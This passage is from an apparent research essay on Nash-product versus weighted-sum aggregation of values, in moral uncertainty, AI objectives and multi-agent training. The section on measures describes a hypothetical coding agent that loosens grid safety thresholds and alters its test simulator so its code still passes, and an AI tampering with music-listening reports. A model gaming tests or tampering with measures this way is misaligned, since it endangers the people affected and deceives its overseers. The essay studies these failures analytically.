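The agent could instead calculate the product for each outcome of the lottery and then average the logarithms. This would rule out the coin, which leaves one theory with nothing whichever way it lands. It also makes the agent an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so it satisfies independence and can't be money-pumped. But it brings back a different problem, which Gustafsson illustrates with a single person. Alice can have 1 for certain or an equal chance of 1.7 or 0.5. The gamble's expected value is 1.1, so she prefers it. The geometric mean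 of 1.7 and 0.5 is 0.92, so the agent refuses the gamble on her behalf, although it affects nobody else.

Alice's utilities already include her attitude to risk, so taking the logarithm of each outcome's utility before averaging adds further caution. The agent can respect each component's preferences about gambles or ensure that no component ends up with nothing, but neither method of averaging does both. For small repeated choices, I would average the utilities before taking logarithms, since good and bad luck even out. For a choice that can't be repeated, averaging the logarithms is closer to what people seem to mean by protecting a value.

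### Two decisions or one

Whether a rule is applied to single decisions or whole plans also matters when no lottery is involved. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. The table gives the utilitarian score first.

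| Donation | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one person and strongly favours the work on extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

Suppose Jenny holds a separate bargain for each choice, with each theory's worst result as the fallback. The theories disagree about the two options in each bargain, so with equal credences the Nash rule selects a fair coin toss. The utilitarian theory assigns 19 points to the donation choice and only 1 to the killing choice, but this difference has no effect when each choice is considered alone, because the Nash rule is scale-invariant. Together, the two coin tosses have an expected result of (0, 0) and a one-in-four chance of both killing someone and funding the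 homeless, a combination that is bad on both theories.

If she bargains once over all four combinations, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk, which gives (9, 9). This follows each theory on the choice where it has more at stake. Measured from a fallback of (−10, −10), each theory gains 19, so the product of the gains is 361, compared with 100 for the two coin tosses. The joint bargain gives the same answer for any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and 95%.

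So separate bargains can add up to a plan that is much worse, by every component's standards, than another the agent could have chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a problem of small worlds. In principle the agent should bargain once over everything it will ever do, but no one can carry out that calculation. A rule is usable only if smaller problems give roughly the same answers as the large one, which is not the case here.

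Expected choiceworthiness does better if the theories share a unit. Letting the two die scores 1 point lower on the utilitarian theory and 19 points higher on the common-sense theory, whether or not Jenny thinks about the donation at the same time. But if Jenny has to create a common unit by rescaling each theory's scores from 0 to 1 separately for each choice, both choices end in ties again. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that this version of expected choiceworthiness also has a problem of small worlds.

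### Plans the agent can decide on

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the right size for a decision isn't arbitrary. A theory of moral uncertainty is meant to help someone decide what to do, so the options should be the plans that person can decide on at the time. They call this *decisionism*, and base it on work by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Nobody can settle on a complete plan for the rest of a normal lifetime, so the options will almost always cover less than that. But Jenny can easily decide on any of her four combinations, so she should bargain over all four and choose (9, 9).

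This gives the right result for Jenny, and it is a sensible way to draw the line. But it makes the advice depend on how much an agent can think about at once. Someone who can plan only one choice at a time should toss two coins, while someone with the same values who can plan several choices together should not. The first person gets worse advice according to both of the theories they hold. Perhaps that is acceptable, since better planners do better at most things, but a weighted sum with a common unit avoids the problem because it needs only local information.

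Decisionism also leaves open what Jenny should do halfway through. Suppose she decides on the joint plan and lets the two die, so that only the donation is left to choose. If she treats it as a new bargain, she tosses a coin for the money, and the expected result of the whole sequence becomes (−0.5, 9.5). The common-sense theory then prevails in the choice with the highest stakes for it, but the donation it conceded in return is no longer guaranteed. Jenny can reach (9, 9) only if she also keeps to the plan, so the reply needs the same commitment as Alice and Bob's.

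Parties can settle issues one at a time without losing the benefits of a joint bargain. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* considers parties who negotiate several issues in sequence, where no agreement takes effect until all are resolved. It proves that the Nash rule then gives the same outcome as a single negotiation over all the issues. No other rule does this while also satisfying efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a condition about improvements in individual issues.

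Jenny therefore treats her first choice as provisional and looks ahead to the second. If she provisionally lets the two die, she then picks the work on extinction risk, because the rule has her compare totals of (9, 9) and (−10, 10) instead of the donation alone. The product for this plan is 361. If she provisionally kills one person, the best she can do afterwards has a product of about 5, so she lets the two die. Keeping a running total of each component's gains, and multiplying the totals, also gives her a reason to honour the plan when the donation comes.

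But running totals don't help with choices that the agent didn't expect. Suppose Jenny doesn't know about the $1 million when she tosses the first coin, and she kills the one person. When the money arrives, the common-sense theory's total is very low. To offset this, the rule allocates about 53% of the donation to homeless people. This raises the common-sense score from −10 to about −9.5, and lowers the utilitarian score from 10 to 0.

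## Wrong weights and missing values under strong optimization

So far the agent has been combining its own values, which it knows. An AI acting on people's behalf could easily get their values wrong. It might give work too much weight and music too little, or not know that music matters. Cross and colleagues showed that an AI that cares about all the right things in the wrong proportions can end up anywhere on the Pareto frontier, including at points where some of those things get nothing. The Nash rule avoids such points if every weight is positive and the fallback is well placed, but the wrong proportions still make the outcome worse.

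### The cost of wrong weights

Suppose the true value of a plan is a weighted geometric mean of the components' gains, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the AI maximizes a product with different weights, v₁, v₂ and so on. (The calculations in this section are mine, except where I name a source.) In the linear budget, where each component's gain is the amount spent on it, the AI divides the money in the proportions v instead of w. The fraction of the attainable value that it achieves is

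(v₁/w₁)^w₁ × (v₂/w₂)^w₂ × … × (vₙ/wₙ)^wₙ = exp(−KL(w, v)),

where KL(w, v) is the sum of wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ) over all the components. Statisticians call this sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of weights are the same and positive otherwise.

If the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the AI uses 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it achieves 79% of the attainable value. This loss is mild given that the AI cut the second component's weight by two-thirds and the third's by half. Small errors hardly matter. Moving two percentage points of weight from the first component to the second reduces the value achieved by about 0.1%.

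Even with a severe error in the weights, the AI achieves some of the attainable value. If it shrinks the third component's weight from 0.2 to 0.01 and scales up the others to match, it achieves 65% of that value. At a weight of one in a thousand it achieves 41%, and at one in a million about 10%. If every component keeps at least half of its proper weight, then every ratio in the formula is at least 1/2, so the AI achieves at least half of the attainable value however many components there are.

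The linear budget turns out to be the worst case, provided that lotteries are available and the AI uses the right fallback. Let the g's be the gains the AI achieves and the h's the gains under the truly best plan. The inequality behind the floor guarantee holds for the AI's own weights:

v₁h₁/g₁ + v₂h₂/g₂ + … + vₙhₙ/gₙ ≤ 1.

The left side is the arithmetic mean, with weights w, of the numbers vᵢhᵢ/(wᵢgᵢ). Their geometric mean can't be larger, so it is also at most 1. That geometric mean equals the true value of the best plan, divided by the true value of the AI's plan, times exp(−KL(w, v)). The AI's plan is therefore worth at least exp(−KL(w, v)) of the best one, whatever the shape of the frontier. With square-root returns, for example, the plan chosen using weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 is worth 89% of the best one instead of 79%.

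### If value really is a sum

These figures apply when the true value is a geometric mean. If it is a weighted sum, the Nash rule wastes resources even when its weights are correct. The table compares several objectives for the linear budget, with true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| What the AI maximizes | Share of attainable value if the truth is a sum | Share if the truth is a geometric mean |
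|---|---|---|
| Sum, correct weights | 100% | 0% |
| Sum, two largest weights swapped | 60% | 0% |
| Product, correct weights | 76% | 100% |
| Product, two largest weights swapped | 68% | 90% |
| Product, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 90% | 79% |
| Product, equal weights | 67% | 93% |

When the AI swaps the two largest weights, maximizing the product achieves more value than maximizing the sum, even if value really is a sum, because a product-maximizer still puts some resources into the component that matters most. But wrong weights don't hurt a sum-maximizer as long as that component still has the largest weight. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, it would still achieve 100% of the possible value.

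An AI that knew the weights here but not whether to add or multiply the components would do better on average by maximizing the product, unless it was more than about 81% confident that value is a sum. This assumes that a given share of the attainable value is equally important in either case.

That advantage depends on there being only a few components. Suppose one component has a weight of 0.1 and 900 others have weights of 0.001 each. If true value is the weighted sum of the components, the AI should spend all its resources on the first, and the product rule with correct weights achieves only about 11% of the maximum. Someone who thinks one arrangement of matter is far better than any other therefore has good reason to object to the product rule, which would spend nine-tenths of the universe on the others.

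### Values left out

If the AI leaves out a component, that component gets nothing, and the true value falls to zero if it is a geometric mean. Suppose the AI leaves out the third component and splits the budget between the first two in the proportions 5 to 3. The result is worth 85% of the maximum if value is a sum, but nothing if it is a geometric mean. With a weight of just one in a million on the third component, the geometric mean would have been a tenth of its maximum.

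The best-known argument that human value is fragile relies heavily on examples in which a value is missing entirely. Carlsmith quotes some from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A future without boredom might consist of one perfect experience repeated forever. Without a concern for contact with reality, people might live in machines that simulate a good life, and without a concern for consciousness, there might be nobody to enjoy anything. Katja Grace has objected that these are rather particular ways of getting values slightly wrong. An AI that cared somewhat too little about variety, rather than not at all, would cause only a small loss under the formula.

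People also disagree about whether the omissions would be fatal. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life inside such a machine. For them, leaving out boredom doesn't reduce the value of the future to zero. Using a geometric mean means assuming that every component on the list is indispensable, and some may not be.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that leaving out things people value is dangerous for a wide range of objectives. In the paper's model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The robot's score always rises when an included attribute rises. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower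 it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score.

A product of the mentioned values is one of these objectives when all the gains are positive, so multiplying does not protect a value that the designers forgot.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, true value first rises and then falls as the system optimizes, and the same happens with any other pair. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with a total of about 14, when 20 was possible. If true value were instead the geometric mean of the four, the final state would have a value of zero.

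Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. A weighted sum with a linear budget doesn't meet the first condition, because trading one component for another can keep increasing the sum without limit. In the budget example, a sum-maximizer that omitted the third component would lose nothing, because it would spend nothing on that component even if it were included.

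One of their remedies doesn't require a complete list of attributes. The human regularly gives the robot a new objective that covers only two attributes, the one that would benefit most from extra resources and the one that would benefit least. The robot holds all the others constant. They prove that this process leads to the best possible state if returns diminish suitably.

We can try this on the three-component budget, with a geometric mean as the true value and an equal split as the starting point. The robot rebalances the first and third components in one round, then the first and second components in the next. The shares are then 51%, 30% and 19%, very close to the ideal of 50%, 30% and 20%, although the robot's objective never included more than two of the three components.

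But the robot has to hold constant many things that nobody has described to it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard. The human also has to notice which value is declining, and the robot must not obstruct the next change to its objective.

### Measures that come apart from values

An AI can include a value in its objective, weight it correctly and still fail to promote it because it maximizes a poor measure of that value. Suppose the AI scores music by the hours of listening that people report. It can raise this score by paying for music or by tampering with the reports. If a pound spent on tampering raises the score by even 1% more than a pound spent on music, the AI spends the whole music budget on tampering. The floor guarantee still holds for the score, but the true gain for music is zero.

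Marklund and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. An electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain its grid software. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This makes a catastrophic blackout much more likely. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them wouldn't help, because the agent keeps both high.

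Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. The limit is the product of two numbers. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The second grows as a capable agent becomes less likely to be able to bring about any particular outcome, because the objective must then identify more acceptable outcomes in case some are impossible. For a coding agent, they suggest that the objective might have to identify millions or billions of outcomes, with terabytes of data to describe each one.

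The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In a second version, outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, but knowing one group's value still gives no information about another's. Valuing outcomes by their components assumes instead that their values are related. If value depends only on how much health, music and knowledge there is, then a few weights are enough to value every possible outcome, and the loss formula applies. If slightly different kinds of happiness differ unpredictably in value, the components are poor predictors of the value of anything unfamiliar. Much of the disagreement about fragile value is about which of these is closer to the truth. I suspect that the answer varies by component, and that health is easier to describe than happiness.

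Carlsmith argues in a more recent essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, that recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. Only the second task involves searching for images that the concept gets wrong. Maximizing a Nash product subjects every factor to the same kind of search.

The rule copes better with another error, treating something useful as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that maximizes its average reward over time. The agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step, or move on to the terminal goal, which people want. The terminal goal carries a large reward, but pursuing it commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward function gives even a small reward for the instrumental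 goal, the agent stays at that goal forever. A product with separate factors for the two goals would rule this out, because never reaching the terminal goal would make one factor zero.

In the linear budget, a false component reduces the true value by a fraction equal to its weight. If the AI treats money as valuable in itself and gives it a weight of 0.2, every real component's share falls by a fifth, and so does the true value. A sum-maximizer that gave money the largest weight would devote the whole budget to it.

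### Whether the AI really multiplies

All these percentages assume that the AI's objective is a product. If the AI learns its objective from examples, the examples may not distinguish a product from a sum. Suppose every choice in training changes each component's gain by about one percent. The logarithm is almost linear over such a small range, so a weighted sum with multipliers of wᵢ/gᵢ ranks nearly all the options in the same order as the product. An AI that learned this sum would do well on the tests, but if it were given a whole budget to divide, it would probably spend everything on one component.

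This is an instance of what Carlsmith considers the closest thing to a formal argument for fragile value. Two utility functions can agree over a narrow range of options but disagree when the agent searches a much wider one. Carlsmith doesn't find the argument conclusive, since we would need to know when and why the agreement breaks down. In this case, we know it breaks down when the options are large enough to change the gains by a sizeable proportion.

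A wrong fallback can also remove the protection, as it did in the division of 1 unit. Suppose the AI lists all three components, measures them properly and uses the correct weights, but sets the third component's fallback at −0.1 instead of 0. That component's share of the budget falls from 20% to 12%, and the AI still achieves 97% of the attainable value. If the AI sets that fallback at −0.25 or lower, the third component gets nothing, so a geometric mean measured from the correct fallback is zero.

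### How hard the AI optimizes

Sceptics about fragile value often question whether an AI would optimize so hard. Carlsmith grants that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world of almost no value to humans, unless those goals put non-trivial weight on something exactly right. If returns are linear, maximizing a product gives that exactly right component a non-trivial share of resources, while maximizing a weighted sum may give it none.

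Carlsmith mainly replies that people needn't build AIs with such goals, and should aim instead for AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse opportunities to seize power. These AIs' values would work more like filters than targets. An honest person, for example, rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, without searching for the most honest action. An AI could have a slightly odd concept of honesty and still reject the same dangerous options as a person would. Carlsmith expects such values to be less fragile than goals about the long-term future, but is open to arguments that they aren't.

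This would make the choice between adding and multiplying less urgent, but people would still have to make it. For example, people who instruct a safe AI to plan their city's budget would still have to tell it how to trade off parks against hospitals.

The more similar two sets of values are, the more extreme the optimization must be to cause trouble. Similar moral theories may have conflicting implications only once new options appear, but human values and a desire for paperclips differ from the start. Carlsmith also notes that some goals are easy to satisfy. For example, an AI that wants at least one paperclip can leave the rest of the universe alone.

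### Sharing power between AIs

People often feel safer with a future in which many agents share power than with one that a single agent controls. Carlsmith asks whether this is justified for someone whose exact values aren't shared by any of those agents. The agents might divide the universe and each optimize its own part, so that one makes paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks. Someone who cares about none of these would find that no better than paperclips everywhere. Carlsmith suspects the intuition may have some merit, but hasn't found a strong argument for it.

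Bargaining between AIs whose values overlap may protect against missing values. An example from a forum discussion supposes that a good future requires happiness, excitement, social contact and meaning, and is worthless if any of them is missing. One of five AIs values all four, and each of the others leaves out a different one. If the AIs merge by averaging their utilities, a future with all four scores 100, and a future that lacks one scores 20, because only the AI that left out that requirement finds the future acceptable. If they multiply their utilities instead, a future that lacks any requirement scores zero, even though four of the five AIs have the wrong values.

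Bargaining can produce the right allocation even when every AI involved has left out something important. Suppose four equally important values share a linear budget, and each of four AIs omits a different value and maximizes the geometric mean of the other three. Any of these AIs acting alone would spend nothing on the value it omits, producing a worthless future. If they instead bargain under the symmetric Nash rule, with nothing spent if they fail to agree, they give each value a quarter of the budget. This is the correct split, and they reach it because each value is included by three of the four AIs.

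The result is fairly robust to mistakes that most of the AIs share. If three of the AIs leave out the same value and the fourth leaves out nothing, that value still gets 1/16 of the budget, and the outcome achieves 84% of the attainable value. If all four leave it out, the outcome is worth nothing. This is a serious limitation, because AIs that learned from similar data might well leave out the same values.

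The AIs also have to agree on a joint plan. If each of the four ran a quarter of the galaxies as it liked, every galaxy would lack one of the values, and the whole universe would be worthless if value requires all four in the same place.

### Compromise in a future shaped by AI

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines what people with different moral views could achieve by trading once AI has made them enormously rich. The most hopeful cases involve views that are easy to satisfy. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy, and both sides would get nearly everything they want.

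The Nash rule produces agreements of this kind. With equal weights, it gives 1% of the resources to a view that needs only 1%, and the other 99% to a view that wants as much as possible.

Two demanding views can also gain if the same resources can serve both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. If such a society achieved 80% of the maximum value on each view, the Nash rule with equal weights would choose it over dividing the resources, which would achieve only 50% on each.

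But Forethought expects little gain from trade between views on which value grows in proportion to resources. Each such view probably has a very specific best use of resources, so no single arrangement is likely to do well on two of them. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different deities, so they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

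When two views have nothing to trade, the Nash rule gives each a share of the resources about equal to its weight, which is the least it can get under the rule. If the correct view has linear returns and 1% of the weight, the future achieves about 1% of the value it could have had. That is much better than nothing but still far short of a near-best future. The loss formula gives a much smaller loss because it assumes that true value is itself a compromise between the components. The 1% figure applies if one of the competing views is simply right.

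The date of the bargain also matters. Forethought points out that people today might get most of what they want from a Nash bargain just by receiving goods whose benefits diminish quickly, such as comfort and security. Once people are very rich, they already have those goods, and their remaining preferences may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. An early bargain could therefore leave far more for everyone else, but it would also fix people's shares before they had much chance to reflect on their values.

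Threats could undo a good deal of this. One group might threaten to mistreat animals to extract resources from another group that cares about them. On views where bad things count for more than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Forethought also warns that if only a few people hold power, the correct view may not be represented among them, and the correct view would then be like a value missing from an AI's list.

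Even so, considerations like these have made William MacAskill, one of the essay's contributors, more hopeful. Forethought reports that he once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. His estimate is now between 5% and 10%.

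## Tests with people and with trained systems

The case for multiplying has so far relied on axioms and invented examples. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested it in *Intuitions of Compromise* by asking people, without mentioning either rule, to choose between options that the sum and the product rank differently.

### What people call the best compromise

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. Each proposal gave every group a stated benefit, such as a shorter wait for an appointment, a cheaper visit or extra years of life. Participants picked the proposal they thought was the "best compromise".

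In one scenario, one proposal would save two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The remaining proposal was no better than the even one for any group. Adding the savings favours the uneven proposal (203 to 153), while multiplying them favours the even one (132,651 to 10,201).

Moore and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and admitted only the 646 of 3,239 applicants who passed a test on reading charts. The survey had four versions, with 102 participants each. One version gave only the numbers. The others added a chart showing each proposal's sum as an area, a chart showing its product as a volume, or both. The table gives the answers for scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101. The first three columns of percentages cover 216 answers per version and the last covers 132.

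| Charts shown | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose neither | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

Random guessing would give 33% for each option. People chose the option with the highest product most often, by a wide margin, even with the chart that makes the sum easier to see. Without charts, the answers were much noisier, and people chose the option with the highest product more often when a different option had the highest sum than when the same option had both.

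That suggests people weren't multiplying, and Moore and colleagues don't assume they were. With equal groups and benefits of 1, 51 or 101, the two rules have different single winners only when one proposal gives 101, 101 and 1 and another gives 51 to everyone. The even proposal also has the largest minimum and no inequality, so people might favor it for either of those reasons.

Participants also preferred the product's choice when benefits were drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101. They preferred it to the minimum rule's choice when the two differed, and to the choice of a sum with a penalty for inequality at every penalty strength that produced a different choice. But at two moderate strengths, the penalized sum always made the same choice as the product in the scenarios tested, so a moderate dislike of inequality would explain the answers equally well.

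The sum and the product usually rank the same option first. They ranked different options first in 0.8% of the possible scenarios with three benefit levels and in about 17% of those with the full range of levels. In three existing datasets of moral and social judgements, they differed in between 0.7% and 1.5% of cases.

### From groups to a single agent

Moore and colleagues point out that the same formulas could describe someone who wants a burger but worries about animal welfare, though the formulas' assumptions might not hold in that case. Groups have a claim to be treated fairly, and a person's love of music may not. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged participants to look for something every group could accept.

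Every group's benefit was also measured in the same dollars, days or years, so participants could compare the gains directly. The best reason for multiplying the components of one agent's value is that such comparisons may be impossible. Participants preferred the options with the highest product even though that reason didn't apply, so fairness between people is the more likely explanation. A more direct test would present the same numbers as one person's enjoyment of music, family and work, and ask which plan is best for that person.

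Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the option with the highest product in 60 to 67 of 72 answers, depending on the help it received, and never chose the one with the highest sum. When the same option had the highest product and the highest sum, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 to 26 of 40 answers. It could calculate sums and products when asked, so it was probably using some other method to identify a compromise. The models tested are now several generations old, so these results don't tell us how current models would choose.

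### Several objectives in one agent

In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) used small grid worlds to test whether training on something like a product protects an objective. Their agent received one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding side effects. In one world it carried bottles to a destination and sometimes dropped one on the way, with a penalty of 50 for leaving it there.

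The agent transformed its estimate of each objective's value, x, before adding the results. The most successful version used

ln(x + 1) for gains, and 1 − e^(−x) for losses.

For gains, this is the symmetric Nash rule with a fallback of −1 instead of 0, so an objective with a value of zero no longer makes an option's whole product zero. For example, values of 0 and 8 score the same as 2 and 2. Losses count for far more than gains. A loss of 5 contributes about −147, which no realistic gain could offset.

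Smith and colleagues, who published a journal version in 2022, found that this agent learned faster than one using the leading method of the time, which put reaching a set level of safety first. Training on several objectives has since spread to language models, at first mostly with fixed weighted sums and more recently with non-linear combinations.

*GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains an assistant on the square root of the product of user welfare and model welfare. "Model welfare" is a training score and has nothing to do with whether the model has experiences. Both welfare scores are weighted sums.

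| Part of the score | Weight in user welfare | Weight in model welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning, so less waiting | 0.3 | none |
| Correct reasoning format | none | 0.2 |
| Sound table of payoffs | none | 0.2 |

Zhu and colleagues wanted a score of zero for either user welfare or model welfare to make the total reward zero, so that training could never leave either one out completely. They also wanted improvements to count for more on whichever score was lower. With user welfare at 0.9 and model welfare at 0.4, the reward is 0.6. Raising model welfare to 0.5 increases the reward to 0.67, while raising user welfare to 1 increases it to only 0.63.

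But the quality of the answer isn't protected in this way, because it is only one term in each sum. A worthless answer that gets full marks for everything else has user welfare of 0.5 and model welfare of 0.6, for a reward of about 0.55. Most users would rate a quick, tidy, wrong answer much lower.

### Did multiplying help?

Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety, using a larger model as a judge. They compared the product with rewards based on user welfare alone, model welfare alone and an equally weighted sum of the two. The table compares the product with the equally weighted sum.

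| Task | Trained on the sum: user, model | Trained on the product: user, model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.417, 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 0.465, 0.753 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 0.656, 0.816 |
| Safety | 0.620, 0.804 | 0.622, 0.824 |

GTAlign's score on the square root of the product was higher than the best alternative's on each task, by 7.2% on average, and its answer quality was 4.9% higher. On three unfamiliar test sets, the average improvements were 10.5% in that score and 7.4% in answer quality, although training on user welfare alone gave slightly better answers on one of them.

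GTAlign is trained on the product of user and model welfare, so it ought to score well on that product. More surprisingly, it also has a higher plain average of the two than the system trained on their sum, on all four tasks. In mathematics, the averages are 0.51 and 0.46. A system trained perfectly on the sum would have the highest possible average, so at least part of GTAlign's advantage must come from how well the training worked. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the product is a useful training signal than that it makes the right trade-offs.

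Three people also rated answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.15 for GTAlign and 3.73 for a version trained only to imitate good answers. They didn't rate the system trained on the sum, so we can't tell from their ratings whether people prefer the results of multiplying to those of adding.

### Choosing between groups of agents

Other work uses the product to measure the outcome of training rather than as the reward. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (October 2026) trained agents in games where they must give up some of their own return to cooperate, in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. They selected settings once by total return and once by Nash welfare, a version of the geometric mean of the agents' returns. Each selection used three training runs, and the final results come from eight new ones.

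In the game Clean Up, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing if waste fills the river, but the agents earn no points for cleaning it.

| Selected by | Apples | Nash welfare | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The second group gives up less than 4% of the harvest, and its poorest agent gets about fifty times as much as the poorest agent in the first group. In the first group, the two poorest agents do 86% of the cleaning.

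The groups differed in more than the selection rule. Agents in the first group could see one another's rewards, and each valued the others' returns as well as its own. Agents in the second group estimated the others' rewards from their own experience and were penalized for inequality. For a given type of agent, the two criteria usually selected the same settings.

Nash welfare did less well in Commons Harvest, where seven agents share apple patches that regrow only if some apples remain. With one type of inequality-averse agent, selecting by total return gave 271 apples and a Nash welfare of 15, but left the poorest agent with almost nothing. Selecting by Nash welfare raised the poorest agent's return to 27 and Nash welfare to 30, but reduced the harvest to 209 apples. Ordinary selfish agents harvested 211 apples and also had a Nash welfare of 30.

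Mohamed and colleagues call this the metric's failure mode, because the agents became equal by producing no more than selfish ones. The poorest agent gained a great deal, so the result is reasonable if the aim is a fair division. But high Nash welfare isn't evidence of cooperation, since the highest welfare in this game, 42, came from agents whose training took no account of the others. Another type of agent harvested 416 apples with a welfare of 36, so more equality didn't require a smaller harvest.

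### Negative returns and offsets

Multiplying negative rewards gives absurd results, since returns of −4 and −4 have the same product as 4 and 4. GTAlign avoids this by computing its reward from scores between 0 and 1. The payoff table in the model's reasoning can contain negative numbers, and there the model is instructed in the training prompt to maximize the sum.

Mohamed and colleagues instead add an offset, c, to each agent's average return R, replace any negative result with zero, and add 1. They then take the geometric mean and subtract 1:

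Nash welfare = exp(average of ln(1 + max(R + c, 0))) − 1.

In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, c is 0, but the extra 1 still prevents a single agent's return of 0 from reducing the score to 0. In a version of Clean Up with three agents, one group had returns of 585, 425 and 0. The group's Nash welfare is 62, although the geometric mean of its returns is 0.

The offset also makes the score depend on units. A fairer group had returns of 335, 260 and 173, and a welfare of about 246. If we counted apples in thousands and still added 1, the first group, which leaves one agent with nothing, would score the equivalent of 312 apples and the fairer group only 254.

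An offset acts as an implicit disagreement point. In Escape Room, a door opens if three of five agents pull a lever at the same time. Pulling costs 1 and leaving through the door earns 10, so if the same three agents always pull, the returns are 10, 10, −1, −1 and −1. Three agents do worse than if everyone did nothing, so the Nash rule would exclude this outcome if doing nothing were the disagreement point. Mohamed and colleagues use an offset of 5 here, which together with the extra 1 puts the disagreement point at −6. The outcome then scores 6.96, compared with 5 for doing nothing.

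They also gave the agents a record of who had done better in earlier episodes. In one such group, the agents shared the lever-pulling. Their total return fell from 17 to about 13, but the poorest agent gained 1.27 on average and Nash welfare rose to 7.50. This outcome would be acceptable even if the fallback were doing nothing.

An offset matters more when the gains are small. Adding 1 hardly changes a return of several hundred apples. In the linear budget of 1 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, adding 0.1 to each gain changes the split to 0.55, 0.29 and 0.16, and adding 1 changes it to 0.875, 0.125 and 0. A constant that programmers might add only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero can therefore remove a component's protection.

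Replacing negative numbers with zero causes a different problem, because it hides the size of a loss. In Commons Harvest, agents can fire beams that deduct 50 points from their targets, and some groups ended with very large losses. Once an agent's return is below zero, losing another thousand points doesn't change the group's Nash welfare.

### Noise near zero

Even when every gain is positive, small gains are hard to handle because the logarithm is steep near zero. An error of 0.01 hardly matters for a gain of 1, but it can double a gain of 0.01.

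Errors that cancel out on average can still bias the result. Suppose a component's true gain is 1, but each measurement is equally likely to give 0.1 or 1.9. If the agent averages the logarithms of these measurements, the component appears to have a gain of about 0.44. The agent will then tend to give it too much because its gain is hard to measure. A single measurement of zero would be worse, since its logarithm is minus infinity.

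Adding 1 before taking logarithms and subtracting it afterwards raises the apparent gain to 0.79, but an offset that large relative to the gain also weakens the component's protection. Averaging many measurements before taking the logarithm is better, as Mohamed and colleagues do with returns over the final part of training. This works for a repeated game because luck can even out across episodes. An agent that faces a decision only once may have just one rough estimate of a component's possible gain, and must choose between an offset that weakens the protection and a score that depends heavily on the error.
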